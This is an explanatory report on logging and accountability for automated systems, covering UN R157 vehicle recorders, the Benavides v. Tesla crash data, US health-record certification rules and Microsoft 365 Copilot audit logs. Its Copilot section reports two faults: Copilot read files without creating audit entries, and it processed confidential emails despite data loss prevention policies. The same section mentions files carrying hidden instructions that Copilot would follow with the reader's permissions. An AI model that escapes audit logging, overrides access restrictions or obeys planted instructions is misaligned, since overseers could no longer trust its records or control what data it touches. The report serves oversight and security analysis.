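If she steers too late and hits a parked works lorry at 18:02:19, the record will show that she had been in control for two seconds before the impact and that the system had warned her seven seconds before she took over. These times can determine who pays. In Great Britain, for example, the insurer is liable under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself.

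The one-second tolerance matters when an investigator compares the entries with outside evidence, such as another driver's dashcam. At 100 km/h the car travels about 28 metres in a second, and an error of that size can leave it unclear whether a crash happened just before the handover or just after it.

The record does not show why the system acted. "Unplanned event" could mean roadworks, heavy rain or an ambulance. The entry would be the same whether a sign had announced the closure 600 metres earlier, making the system's warning late, or a worker had put out the cones a moment before, making it prompt. The recorder does not store images, speeds, distances or the objects the software recognised. The event data recorder adds some information about the car's movement, but not about how the software interpreted the road. If the software had never detected the closure, the record would probably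 show only an activation, a collision and the crash recorder's trigger.

The drafters accepted these limits. According to the meeting record in UNECE's *UN R157* (2022), the group responsible for the recorder said its main objective was to monitor overall safety performance and identify when the automated system was in control. The working party agreed that others could use the data to settle liability, but that this was not the goal.

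A list also needs maintenance. In 2022 UNECE adopted amendments that added lane changes and raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h. Within months, the drafters proposed correcting one listed event to refer to abandoning the lane change "manoeuvre" instead of the "procedure". The procedure starts with the indicator, so under the original wording a car that signalled but never began to change lanes might have had to log an abandoned lane change. This upkeep is manageable for a system that does one job on one type of road.

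### Benavides v. Tesla

The Tesla in the best-known dispute over crash data had no recorder of this kind. Regulation No. 157 does not cover driver assistance systems like Autopilot, which required the driver to watch the road throughout. The crash also happened a year before the regulation existed, and in the United States, which does not use UN approvals.

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when it hit a parked Chevrolet. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Chevrolet. She died and he was seriously injured, according to Local 10's *Tesla verdict rocked by hacker-recovered data in fatal autopilot crash case* (2025). Her family and Angulo sued Tesla, and they needed to know what Autopilot had detected and done in the seconds before the crash.

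The car had collected that information. Electrek (2025), a news site on electric vehicles that reviewed the trial transcripts, reports that within about three minutes of the crash the car sent Tesla's servers a "collision snapshot" containing video, data from the car's internal network and its crash recorder data. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, published in the Washington Post, reports that the server confirmed receipt and the car then "unlinked" its own copy, marking it for deletion. Witnesses testified that this is standard practice for Teslas. Once the car had unlinked its copy, Tesla held the only one that could be read without specialist work.

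During the lawsuit, Tesla claimed that it could not find the data. The plaintiffs' side then obtained the car's original Autopilot computer from the Florida Highway Patrol and worked on it under controlled conditions, according to ITC.ua's *Hacker recovers Tesla's data cache from fatal 2019 crash*. They had help from a hacker known online as greentheonly, who recovers data from damaged Teslas and had warned the lawyers that simply turning the computer on could destroy evidence. Marking a file for deletion normally removes the reference to it but leaves the contents in place until the computer needs the space, and a running computer keeps writing new data that can overwrite them.

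The hacker worked on his laptop from a forensic copy of the computer's memory. FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling* (2025), quoting the Washington Post, reports that he found the snapshot within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it. He used the data to make an annotated video of what he says Autopilot detected. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* reports that the video shows the system plotting a path straight through Angulo's vehicle, which was behind reflectors and signs marking the end of the road. ITC.ua reports that Autopilot detected the pedestrians just before the collision.

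Electrek accuses Tesla of deliberately withholding the missing data and misdirecting the police. The Washington Post reports that a manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably deleted the central copy too. Tesla said it had not believed it still had the data. One of its lawyers said the company was glad to have found it, and called it "an amazingly helpful piece of information".

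The confirmation message is strong evidence that the snapshot reached Tesla's servers on the night of the crash. It cannot show who later deleted the central copy, why they deleted it, or whether the people who answered the plaintiffs' requests knew it had existed. Electrek treats a cover-up as beyond doubt, but the confirmation message alone cannot support that certainty.

Tesla also argued that the data did not change who caused the crash. It said McGee was solely at fault because he was speeding, with his foot on the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's speed control, while he looked for a phone he had dropped. McGee admitted that he had been distracted. The plaintiffs accepted that he shared the blame but argued that Tesla had designed the system badly. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports their two main criticisms,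 that Tesla did not restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and did not adequately check whether drivers were paying attention.

On 1 August 2025, the jury found Tesla partly liable. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) puts the award at $42.5 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, and describes the verdict as a departure from earlier cases in which Tesla successfully blamed the driver. Four weeks later, Tesla asked the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that the award violated Florida law and constitutional due process.

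It is hard to tell how much the missing data contributed to the verdict. In discussing the punitive damages, Marquette University Law School mentions suggestions at trial that Tesla had deleted data. But juries don't publish their reasoning, and these damages could also reflect anger about how Tesla marketed Autopilot.

### Who holds the log

Whatever Tesla's motives were, the victims depended on a log held by the company they were suing. They didn't own the car and had no account with Tesla, so they had to get the data through discovery, the court procedure by which each side must hand over relevant documents. Discovery works only if the party that receives a request searches properly and admits what it finds. A log that only one interested party holds is therefore weak evidence. The other side will suspect the company of selecting any data that supports it, and if data is missing, nobody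 can tell whether that was deliberate.

US federal judges can punish a company for losing electronic data by instructing the jury to presume that the data was unfavourable to the company, but only if they find that it intended to deprive the other side of the data. The company itself usually holds the evidence of that intent. Someone must also first show that the data existed, which in this case took a hacker and a computer that happened to be in police custody.

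Tamper-evident logging alone would not have solved this problem, because only someone with a right to inspect Tesla's servers could have used it to detect a missing entry. The victims needed either that right or a second copy outside Tesla's control. They had a second copy only because the car's computer happened not to have overwritten it yet.

Keeping the only log in the car would also put the evidence at risk. The driver or owner has an interest in what it shows too, and a driver who was in control at the time of a crash might want the recorder wiped. A fire could also destroy it. If the car uploads the log and keeps its own copy, two parties hold the evidence, and it survives if either one loses or deletes its copy. In the Florida case, the car's software deleted its own copy as soon as the server confirmed receipt.

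A recorder like the one in Regulation No. 157 would have helped with part of this. The police could have read it through the diagnostic port, without asking Tesla to search its servers, and seen whether the system was on. They could probably also have seen whether McGee was pressing the accelerator, because the regulation requires an entry when the driver's use of the accelerator triggers a transition demand. If Tesla's account was right, that entry would have supported it.

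But the plaintiffs' case was about design, so they wanted to know what the software had detected and where it had planned to go. Regulation No. 157 does not require the recorder to store this data. Manufacturers have reasons not to share it freely, since it can reveal how their software works and contains images of bystanders. The most informative data is therefore the hardest to share, and it usually stays with the manufacturer.

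Regulation No. 157 would also have prevented the crash as it happened, because a lane keeping system approved under it can operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The plaintiffs said Autopilot lacked a similar limit.

### Newer rules in China and at the UN

*Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024), China's national standard GB 44497-2024 for these recorders, appeared in August 2024 and took effect in January 2026. IGARR's *China* (2023) reported that the draft would require a recorder in cars with an automated driving system at level 3 or above, where the system drives by itself under certain conditions. The standard's consultation draft had separate recording requirements for two types of system, and sections on data elements, storage, reading, information security and crash resistance. Its structure was therefore much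 like that of the UN's recorder rules.

Regulation No. 157 covers only lane keeping, but the UN has meanwhile written a broader regulation, provisionally numbered 185. It covers automated driving systems in general, in vehicles from small cars to buses and lorries. UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the text in June 2026, but it is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months, so it can take effect no earlier than the end of January 2027.

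The new regulation relies less on fixed tests than its predecessor. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said that it relies more on the manufacturer's safety management system, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring and reporting after release. The data that vehicles record therefore matters more. UN News (2026) reports that each vehicle must have a storage system so that safety-relevant data is "recorded and available for oversight".

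The recorder rules have their own annex and cover more than flags. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) describes a correction, proposed in April 2026 with the recorder group's agreement, that would make camera images mandatory from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), the working party revised the data recording specifications again before the June vote.

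Images of that kind would fill much of the gap in Regulation No. 157. In the roadworks example, an investigator could see whether the cones and the lorry were in plain view during the seven seconds before the collision. In Key Largo, the images would probably have shown the signs at the end of the road and the parked car. They would not show whether the software had recognised the signs or the car, so settling a dispute about design would require more data from the manufacturer.

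Access to the recorder is also more sensitive when it stores images, since they can show bystanders' faces and number plates. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a summary by the British transport research consultancy TRL, lists the requirements emerging in UN rules for these recorders, including a defined retention period, protection against tampering, and access for "authorised parties" in a secure and standardised format. Crash victims would benefit directly only if national law counts them, or an investigator acting for them, as authorised.

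The new rules do not yet change anything for American victims. Countries that don't use UN approvals, including the United States, have a parallel text called a global technical regulation, which is not binding until a government turns it into domestic law. In January 2026 the US delegation said it intended to publish the draft for public comment.

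## US health record software: access, audit and clinician feedback

For about fifteen years, the United States has certified health record software, the programs in which doctors and hospitals keep patients' notes, orders and test results. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), writes the certification criteria. In American health rules, "provider" means a doctor or hospital, and "developer" means the company that makes the software.

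Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals and clinicians need certified software to avoid Medicare payment cuts, as National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) explains. Uncertified products are therefore hard to sell. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) cites survey data in which 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified system in 2024.

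### Access and audit as testable criteria

The certification criteria are in section 170.315 of title 45 of the federal regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *ONC certification criteria for Health IT*. Paragraph (d) covers privacy and security, and paragraph (b)(11) covers decision support, meaning the alerts, reminders and predictions the software shows clinicians.

| Criterion | What the software must do | How a tester can check it |
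|---|---|---|
| (d)(1) Authentication, access control, authorisation | Verify each user against a unique identifier; determine which health information the user may reach and which actions the user may perform | Log in with valid and invalid credentials, then try the same action from an account that has permission and one that doesn't |
| (d)(2) Auditable events and tamper-resistance | Record actions on health information; have logging on by default; let only a limited set of users turn it off, and record when they do; be unable to change, overwrite or delete entries; detect alterations | Change a test patient's record and look for the entry; try to turn off logging from an ordinary account; alter the log from outside and see whether the software notices |
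| (d)(3) Audit reports | Let a user produce a report for a chosen period and sort the entries by each recorded field | Run a report for one day and sort it by patient |
| (b)(11) Decision support, feedback clause | Let users send electronic feedback on certain alerts; let a limited set of users export it | Respond to an alert, export the feedback and check the fields |

The audit criterion sets stricter rules for the log itself than Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which does not require a log to be tamper-evident. The criterion bans deletion only by the health record software, so it also requires a way to detect changes, because a database administrator could still edit the stored log with another tool.

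The log must record the user, the patient, the type of action and the time. A privacy officer who receives a complaint about snooping can sort the entries by patient to find out who opened the file. The access criterion lets the hospital keep other staff out, but the hospital decides which permissions each job needs.

Passing a certification test does not guarantee that software meets the requirements being tested. In May 2017 the US Department of Justice announced that eClinicalWorks, a large developer of health record software, would pay $155 million to settle claims that it had obtained its certification falsely. The government alleged that the company had typed the 16 drug codes needed for the test directly into its software instead of programming it to retrieve any code from a full database. It also alleged that the software's audit log did not accurately record what users did.

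Four months later ONC stopped requiring tests for many criteria, including access control and audit logs, and began accepting developers' own declarations that their products comply. ONC's *Clinical decision support (CDS)* records the change for the decision support criterion then in force. A false declaration can still lead to a fraud case like the one against eClinicalWorks, but only if someone discovers the fault.

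### Which alerts the feedback duty covers

ONC (2024) introduced the decision support criterion in January 2024 in a rule known as HTI-1 ("Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability"). The criterion replaced an older one, (a)(9), at the start of 2025 and divides decision support into two kinds.

Evidence-based interventions apply human-written rules, usually drawn from medical guidelines, such as a warning that appears whenever someone orders a certain painkiller for a patient with poor kidney function. Predictive interventions use models that "derive relationships from training data", according to the definition quoted in ONC's *Decision support interventions*. A score for a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is predictive if a machine-learning model produces it. The developer decides which definition its tool meets, and ONC does not assess individual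 tools.

The feedback duty covers only evidence-based interventions, not the machine-learned tools that most people would call AI. This limit was a late change from ONC's 2023 proposal, summarised in *Decision Support Interventions (DSI) and Predictive Models* (2023), in which ONC expected feedback to support quality improvement for every kind of decision support. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) describes the covered interventions as alerts, warnings and other support "actively presented in your clinical workflow", which would exclude a reference page that a doctor has to look up.

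It is less clear whether the duty covers drug interaction warnings. The older definition, which National Law Review quotes, described evidence-based interventions as those offered "in addition to" checks for drugs that conflict with each other or with a patient's allergies. On that reading, the duty did not cover some of the most frequent warnings in a hospital.

### One alert, from the rule to the report

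Suppose a hospital wants to remind doctors to check potassium in patients taking a diuretic, a drug that increases urine output and can disturb blood potassium. A pharmacist on its software team switches on a rule that shows the reminder if the patient has had no potassium result in the past 30 days. The regulation text in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) requires the software to let a "limited set of identified users" configure such rules according to their role. A ward doctor normally can't change the 30 days to 60.

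In March the laboratory changes the code under which it reports potassium, but nobody updates the reminder rule. The rule still searches for the old code, finds no recent results and starts showing the reminder for patients whose potassium tests are up to date. A doctor on ward 6 sees the reminder for a patient tested that morning, dismisses it and leaves a comment.

ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024) lists six fields that the feedback record must hold. Hers could read:

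| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Intervention | Potassium reminder, diuretics |
| Action taken | Dismissed |
| User feedback, if any | "Potassium was checked this morning" |
| User | The doctor's user ID |
| Date | 24 March 2026 |
| Location | Ward 6 |

The audit log separately records that the clinician opened the patient's file at 09:14 and prescribed the drug at 09:16. The audit criterion does not expressly require the log to record that the reminder appeared or that the pharmacist changed its settings.

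The six fields are only the minimum. They don't include the patient, the time of day or the version of the rule, which a good product would add. With the minimum record, if the doctor dismissed the same reminder for nine patients that day, the pharmacist couldn't tell which comment concerned which patient, and would have to ask her or guess from the audit log. The pharmacist can ask because the record includes the user's identity, but that may also discourage a junior doctor from complaining about a rule that her head of department wrote.

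Software must let a limited set of identified users export the feedback in a computable format, which a program can sort and count. Ontada's *Submit feedback on Clinical Decision Support (CDS)*, a help page for the iKnowMed cancer record system, describes how one developer handles feedback. The clinician clicks a question mark in the top navigation bar, chooses "Decision Support Feedback" from a menu and fills in a form. Users with the right permission can read the answers in a report. A busy doctor is less likely to open a help menu than to type a few words in the alert itself.

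The criterion does not require anyone to read the export, reply to the doctor or fix the rule. Oregon's policy for its state agencies does call for a commitment to do these things. If the pharmacist reads the export in April and finds forty comments about recent tests, she'll probably trace the fault to the laboratory code within an hour. If nobody reads it, the reminder keeps appearing and doctors learn to dismiss it, even for patients who need a test. Patients have no access to this channel, and any right they have to contest a decision comes from other law.

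### What an override means

Clinicians dismiss a large share of alerts, so a dismissal alone is poor evidence of a fault. Nanji, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, examined 157,483 alerts on about two million drug orders. Doctors overrode 52.6% of the alerts. The researchers checked 600 overrides against patients' charts, using agreed criteria for each type of alert, and judged 53% appropriate.

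Two types of alert show why the override rate misleads. Doctors overrode 77% of allergy warnings and 78% of warnings about kidney function, but the researchers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney ones. The allergy overrides may have been appropriate because the chart listed an old or mild reaction. A hospital that used the override rate to decide which alerts to switch off would have treated the two types alike.

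The usual explanation for dismissing a correct alert is alert fatigue, in which people who see too many warnings stop reading them. Ancker, Edwards, Nosal and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*. The likelihood that clinicians accepted a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit, and it also fell as more of the reminders were repeats. Workload as such had no detectable effect. The fatigue may therefore come mostly from the alerts themselves, and a broken rule that triggers thousands of alerts probably makes people ignore the working rules too, so finding broken rules is urgent. The study was observational, however, so something else about visits with many reminders could explain part of the fall.

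### Evidence from the comments

A written comment gives more information than a click. In *Cranky comments* (2019), Aaron, McEvoy, Ray and colleagues tested whether the comments clinicians typed when overriding alerts could help find broken alert rules. They took every rule in their hospital system with at least 10 such comments, 120 in all, and read a sample of the comments on each. They classified 62 rules as broken, 13 as working but improvable, and 45 as not broken.

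The researchers then ranked the 120 rules using three automatic methods and checked whether the broken rules ranked highest. One measure was the number of broken rules in the top 20, which would be about ten in a random order because about half of the 120 were broken. The other was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen broken rule above a randomly chosen one that isn't broken. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

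| Ranking method | Broken rules in the top 20 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Number of comments | 8 | 0.487 |
| List of words typical of annoyed users | 16 | 0.723 |
| Simple statistical classifier trained on sample comments | 17 | 0.738 |

The number of comments on a rule did not help identify broken rules, perhaps because doctors also comment on working rules to give sound clinical reasons for an exception. Searching the comments for a list of words that express irritation worked almost as well as the trained classifier, and a small hospital without data scientists could use such a list. The broken rules made up 26% of all rules active in the system, which the researchers called a lower bound and much higher than they had expected.

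The researchers read comments to decide which rules were broken, then tested whether comments could identify those rules, so some of the agreement may come from using the same material twice. Independently checking each rule's logic would have been a harder test. The results also come from a single organisation.

Clinicians' comments also can't reveal an alert that has stopped appearing. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman, McEvoy and colleagues, 2016) describes a reminder to test the thyroid function of patients on the heart drug amiodarone. The reminder stopped working after someone changed the drug's internal code in another system, and the fault went unnoticed for years. Unlike in the potassium example, doctors had no alert to dismiss or complain about, so only a count of how often each alert appeared would have exposed the drop.

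More recent work addresses the labour of reading clinicians' comments on alerts. *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy, Wright and colleagues, 2024) examined a year of comments at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Two physicians and the language model GPT-4 separately summarised the comments on eight alerts. Five specialists rated GPT-4's summaries as more complete and more useful than the physicians', and about as clear and accurate. The study was small and did not measure whether anyone improved an alert as a result. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4, so writing the summaries is unlikely to be the obstacle now, but a hospital still has to assign someone to change the alert rules.

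### Predictive tools and what clinicians can't see

There is an argument for ONC's decision to leave predictive tools out of the feedback duty. The ward doctor knew that the potassium reminder was wrong because the result was in the chart. If a model warns her that a patient who looks well may develop sepsis, she can't know whether it is right, so her comment would mostly record her opinion at the time. If she then gives antibiotics and the patient stays well, she still won't know whether the warning was false or the treatment worked.

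Clinician feedback also misses cases where a model should have raised an alert but didn't. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles, Donnelly and colleagues tested a sepsis model from Epic, the largest American developer of hospital record software, on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model raised an alert in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis. Doctors could have complained about the false alarms, but the researchers had to compare the model's scores with what later happened to the patients to find the missed cases. Epic has since revised the model, so these figures describe an old version.

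These are reasons to add outcome monitoring, but they don't justify dropping comments altogether. A clinician can tell at once that a sepsis warning is pointless for a patient already being treated for sepsis, or that the model has used another patient's blood pressure. The criterion doesn't prevent developers from offering the same feedback form for predictive tools.

Hospitals don't reliably do the monitoring either. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein, Apathy and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had checked for bias. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance recommending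 ongoing quality monitoring and confidential reporting of safety events involving AI.

### The proposal to cut the criteria

On 29 December 2025 ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and revised seven. The removals included all 13 privacy and security criteria, and Mondaq's *ASTP/ONC's Year-End Moves Mark a Strategic Pivot in Federal Health IT Policy* lists audit reports and multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone) among them. For decision support, the proposal would have abolished what ONC calls the AI "model card", a set of facts about each tool, known as source attributes, such as who developed it, what data went into it and how well it did in tests.

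ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* justifies the cuts on the grounds that the capabilities were already well established in products, duplicated other regulations or impeded innovation. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Information Session* (2026) estimates that developers would save more than 1.4 million hours of compliance work in the first year, about 4,000 hours each. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cited the model card's lack of demonstrated clinical utility.

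The duplication argument has some merit for security, since the federal HIPAA Security Rule already requires hospitals to control access to electronic health information and record activity in their systems. But HIPAA puts that duty on hospitals, which can't use an audit function that the developer never built. In one of more than 6,400 public comments, the American Hospital Association similarly warned that removing the security criteria could inappropriately shift risk and cost from developers to providers, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026). It also asked ONC to keep the decision support criterion unchanged.

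ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026 and accepted most of the hospitals' security argument. The rule removes 14 criteria, revises seven and leaves 39 unchanged, including those for access control, audit logs and audit reports. ONC said it would consider its approach to security certification in a future rule, so it isn't certain that the security criteria will remain in the long term. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, and some of the removals take effect on 1 January 2027.

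The final rule went against the hospitals on decision support. It removes the source attributes for both kinds of intervention, along with the duty to manage the risks of predictive ones. National Law Review reports ONC's reasoning that, according to developers, most clinical users did not engage with this information. That is a fair objection to showing a doctor a model card during a ward round, but a weaker objection to having one, because the committee that chooses a sepsis tool for the whole hospital needs to know what data it was trained on. Among the hospitals in Nong and colleagues' survey that used predictive models, 39% had not checked accuracy on their own patients, so they had little else to go on. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that commenters from hospitals and clinical practice argued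 that the change leaves them to vet AI themselves.

The rule keeps the requirement for a clinician feedback channel, which is still limited to evidence-based interventions and is now in paragraph (b)(11)(ii)(B). It also deletes the phrase that set drug interaction and allergy checks apart from other evidence-based interventions, which may bring some of those warnings within the feedback requirement. A separate criterion requiring software to be able to receive health information sent by patients ends on 1 January 2027.

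Developers may keep a function after its criterion is removed. Hospitals that want model cards can ask for them in their contracts, although a small rural hospital has much less bargaining power than a large chain. HHS estimates savings of more than $1.5 billion, but Legal 500 notes that ONC assumes developers will invest the money in new technology instead of lowering prices. The EHR Association (2026), which represents the developers, welcomed several of the changes while still evaluating the rule.

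ONC is working on a successor, HTI-6, which it could propose before the end of 2026. It has said it may return to AI oversight in HTI-6. It also postponed a decision on its proposal to state expressly that the rules against withholding health records cover access and use by automated processes, including autonomous AI systems.

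## Microsoft 365 Copilot and the gaps in its audit log

When an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot a question, the software chooses which files to read, whereas a nurse opening a patient's file makes that choice herself and the log records it. Copilot works across Microsoft 365, the subscription suite that includes Word, Outlook, the chat program Teams, and SharePoint, where companies keep shared files. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), an article on a site for the suite's administrators, puts the number of paid Copilot seats at 15 million. Microsoft is the provider, and each company that subscribes is a deployer.

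### From a question to a log entry

If a sales manager asks Copilot what the company has decided about its Leeds office, Copilot searches with her permissions, unlike AI agents that have their own credentials. Microsoft states that Copilot shows only company data that the user has at least permission to view, and that rule depends on how the search works.

This kind of search usually relies on an index, which software builds by splitting the company's files into passages and storing a list of numbers that represents the meaning of each one. A question about closing the Leeds site can then match a passage about ending a lease. The search passes the best matches to the language model with the question, and the model writes its answer from them. The permission check has to happen before the passages reach the model. Once a passage from the pay file is in the model's input, only the model's behaviour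 keeps it out of the answer, and users can often get a model to repeat text it was supposed to withhold.

Engineers can filter results by permission after the search or during it. If they filter afterwards, the software might take the twenty best matches, find that eighteen come from board papers the sales manager can't open, and answer from the other two, missing useful passages just further down the list that she is allowed to read. Filtering during the search avoids this but normally relies on a copy of each file's permissions in the index. If someone removes her from a folder at noon and the index updates at one o'clock, she keeps her access for an extra hour. Saltzer and Schroeder described this problem with remembered permission checks in 1975. A second check against the live permissions, just before the passages go to the model, prevents it.

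Sensitivity labels, which are marks such as "Confidential" on a file or email, can further restrict Copilot. If a label encrypts a file, Copilot can summarise it only if the user has the right to extract its content as well as view it, so someone may be able to read a contract on screen but not get a summary. An administrator can also write a rule, called a data loss prevention policy, that stops Copilot from processing anything with a particular label, even when the user can open it.

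Finally, the system writes an audit entry. Using the fields in Microsoft's documentation, the entry for the sales manager's question might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| User, time and application | Her account; 14 May 2026, 10:05; Copilot Chat |
| Model | Name, version and publisher |
| Messages | Reference numbers of her question and of the answer |
| First file | Leeds lease.docx; its address; label "General"; read; success |
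| Second file | Board minutes.docx; its address; label "Confidential"; failure; name of the policy that blocked it |

The entry can also flag a file that contains hidden instructions for Copilot. These are dangerous because Copilot would follow them with the reader's permissions, not the author's. The entry doesn't include the text of the question or the answer, so an investigator has to find the stored conversation separately and match it to the entry by reference number.

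### Old permissions and a faster search

Filtering by permission protects a file only if its permissions are right. John (2026) reports in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* that many employees can see far more than anyone intended, through sites open to the whole company, public links, and group memberships that nobody has reviewed in years. Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks in deploying Copilot. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that excess access tends to go unnoticed.

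Before Copilot, a pay spreadsheet in a folder open to all staff was a mistake with limited consequences, because an employee had to suspect that it existed, find the right site and recognise the file name. With Copilot, an employee who asks what salary to aim for at her next review might get an answer based on her colleagues' pay, even though she has broken no rule and the access check has worked as designed.

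The TikTok sketch in John's title is fiction. In it, an employee asks Copilot for help with her quarterly goals and learns from a restructuring file that her job ends in February. But Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, told John that his firm had seen many cases of AI agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had access. He said companies built their permission systems assuming that enough friction would deter curious people, but agents don't get tired. Zenity sells monitoring for AI agents and he gave no figures, so his remark is weak evidence of how often this happens, though his argument about friction doesn't depend on the frequency.

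Microsoft offers several controls with different effects. Restricted Content Discovery hides a site from Copilot and from company-wide search but leaves permissions unchanged. This makes the site's files harder to find, but people who already had access can still open them with a link. A restricted access control policy limits a site to a named group and blocks everyone else, even if they have an old link. Only this control brings the site closer to least privilege. Restricted SharePoint Search confines search to a list of approved sites, and Microsoft describes it as a temporary measure while a company reviews its permissions.

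The audit log can help with that review. An administrator could use it to list every file that Copilot read for someone outside the department that owns the file, and review the most sensitive ones first. But the list is useful only if the log records every file that Copilot read, which it didn't for part of 2025.

### Summaries without a record

On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, who works at the security training company Pistachio, noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the audit log recording that it had read it. His account for Pistachio, *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, explains that a user could cause this deliberately without any technical skill. It could also happen by accident, which is how Korman found it while testing a product that relied on the log. One of his examples is an employee who collects company files before leaving to start a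 competitor. The permissions would allow every read, so the log is the only safeguard that could expose the employee.

Korman reported the fault to Microsoft's security response centre the same day. By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, although Microsoft still listed the report as one it was trying to reproduce. On 2 August Microsoft told him that the full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish from the 18th. In a call on 14 August it said it had no plans to inform customers.

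Korman had expected a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities that security teams monitor. Microsoft first replied that it assigns one when customers need to take action, and that this fix would reach Copilot automatically. After he pointed to its published policy, Microsoft said it would not issue one because it had rated the fault "important", not "critical". Korman accepts that this second reason fits the policy, but he thinks the policy is wrong.

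Microsoft's first reason holds only for the software. Customers had nothing to install, but they did need to treat their Copilot log entries from before 18 August as possibly incomplete. A hospital that relied on the log to meet its HIPAA duties, or a company that had given Copilot entries to a court, would have wanted to know this, and only Microsoft could have told all its customers.

The account of the correspondence comes from one side. Korman later added that Bargury had found and disclosed the same problem a year earlier. If so, the gap was open for much longer than the six weeks between Korman's report and the fix. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, notes that nobody had reported direct harm. The lack of reports is less reassuring than usual, because an employee who misused the fault would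 have left no entry in the audit log.

Office365ITPros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) provides independent evidence that the fix worked. In its test, a request of the kind that had caused the gap produced an audit entry listing the files that Copilot had consulted. The fix did not fill in the older entries.

### Confidential emails in early 2026

The second fault affected a restriction on Copilot rather than the audit log. A data loss prevention policy should stop Copilot from using labelled items, and normally it does. Office365ITPros shows this with an email labelled "Confidential" about an invented Project Bunny. When asked about the project, Copilot answered that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content.

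However, Copilot Chat summarised messages in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their confidential labels and the policy. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* places the fault in the chat's "work tab". Customers first reported it on 21 January 2026, and Microsoft blamed a "code issue" in its advisory of 3 February. By 10 February, Microsoft was rolling out a fix to customers' systems.

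Microsoft said it had "identified and addressed" the problem, according to BBC reporting relayed by Shrivastava (2026) in *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users*. It said that its access controls and data protection policies had stayed in place and that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see, but acknowledged that Copilot should have excluded the protected content. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, had posted a notice about the fault on an IT support page. It told the BBC that the emails had remained visible only to their authors and that no patient data had been exposed.

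The statement about access is plausible, since the emails were in the user's own mailbox, but it matters less to a company that wrote the policy for another reason. A law firm, for example, might have promised a client that no AI system would process its documents. Copilot would break that promise by reading a draft, even if the only person who saw the summary was allowed to read the draft.

Office365ITPros points out that confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items, which makes it an easy folder to test before release. The writer also wanted a post-incident report from Microsoft, because the advisory didn't make clear whether the error had always existed or had come with a recent change. Without knowing when the error began, a company can't tell how far back to look.

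Microsoft did notify administrators this time, through the advisory, about two weeks after the first reports. The writer, whose own organisation was affected, still learned of the fault from a reader's comment. Administrators could also have looked for it in the audit log, where each entry gives the label of every item that Copilot read. Under a policy that excludes confidential items, the log should show no successful reads of them. An administrator who checked this every morning could have caught the fault on the first day, provided the entries were accurate.

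### Three entries in a chain

A tamper-evident log would not have filled the 2025 gap, although a company might ask for one after a gap like this. It would prevent some disputes over records.

The technique uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, any change to the text gives a different one, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second text with the same code. The codes below are invented and shortened, since real ones are long (SHA-256, a common function, produces 64 characters).

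| Entry | Text | Input to the hash function | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
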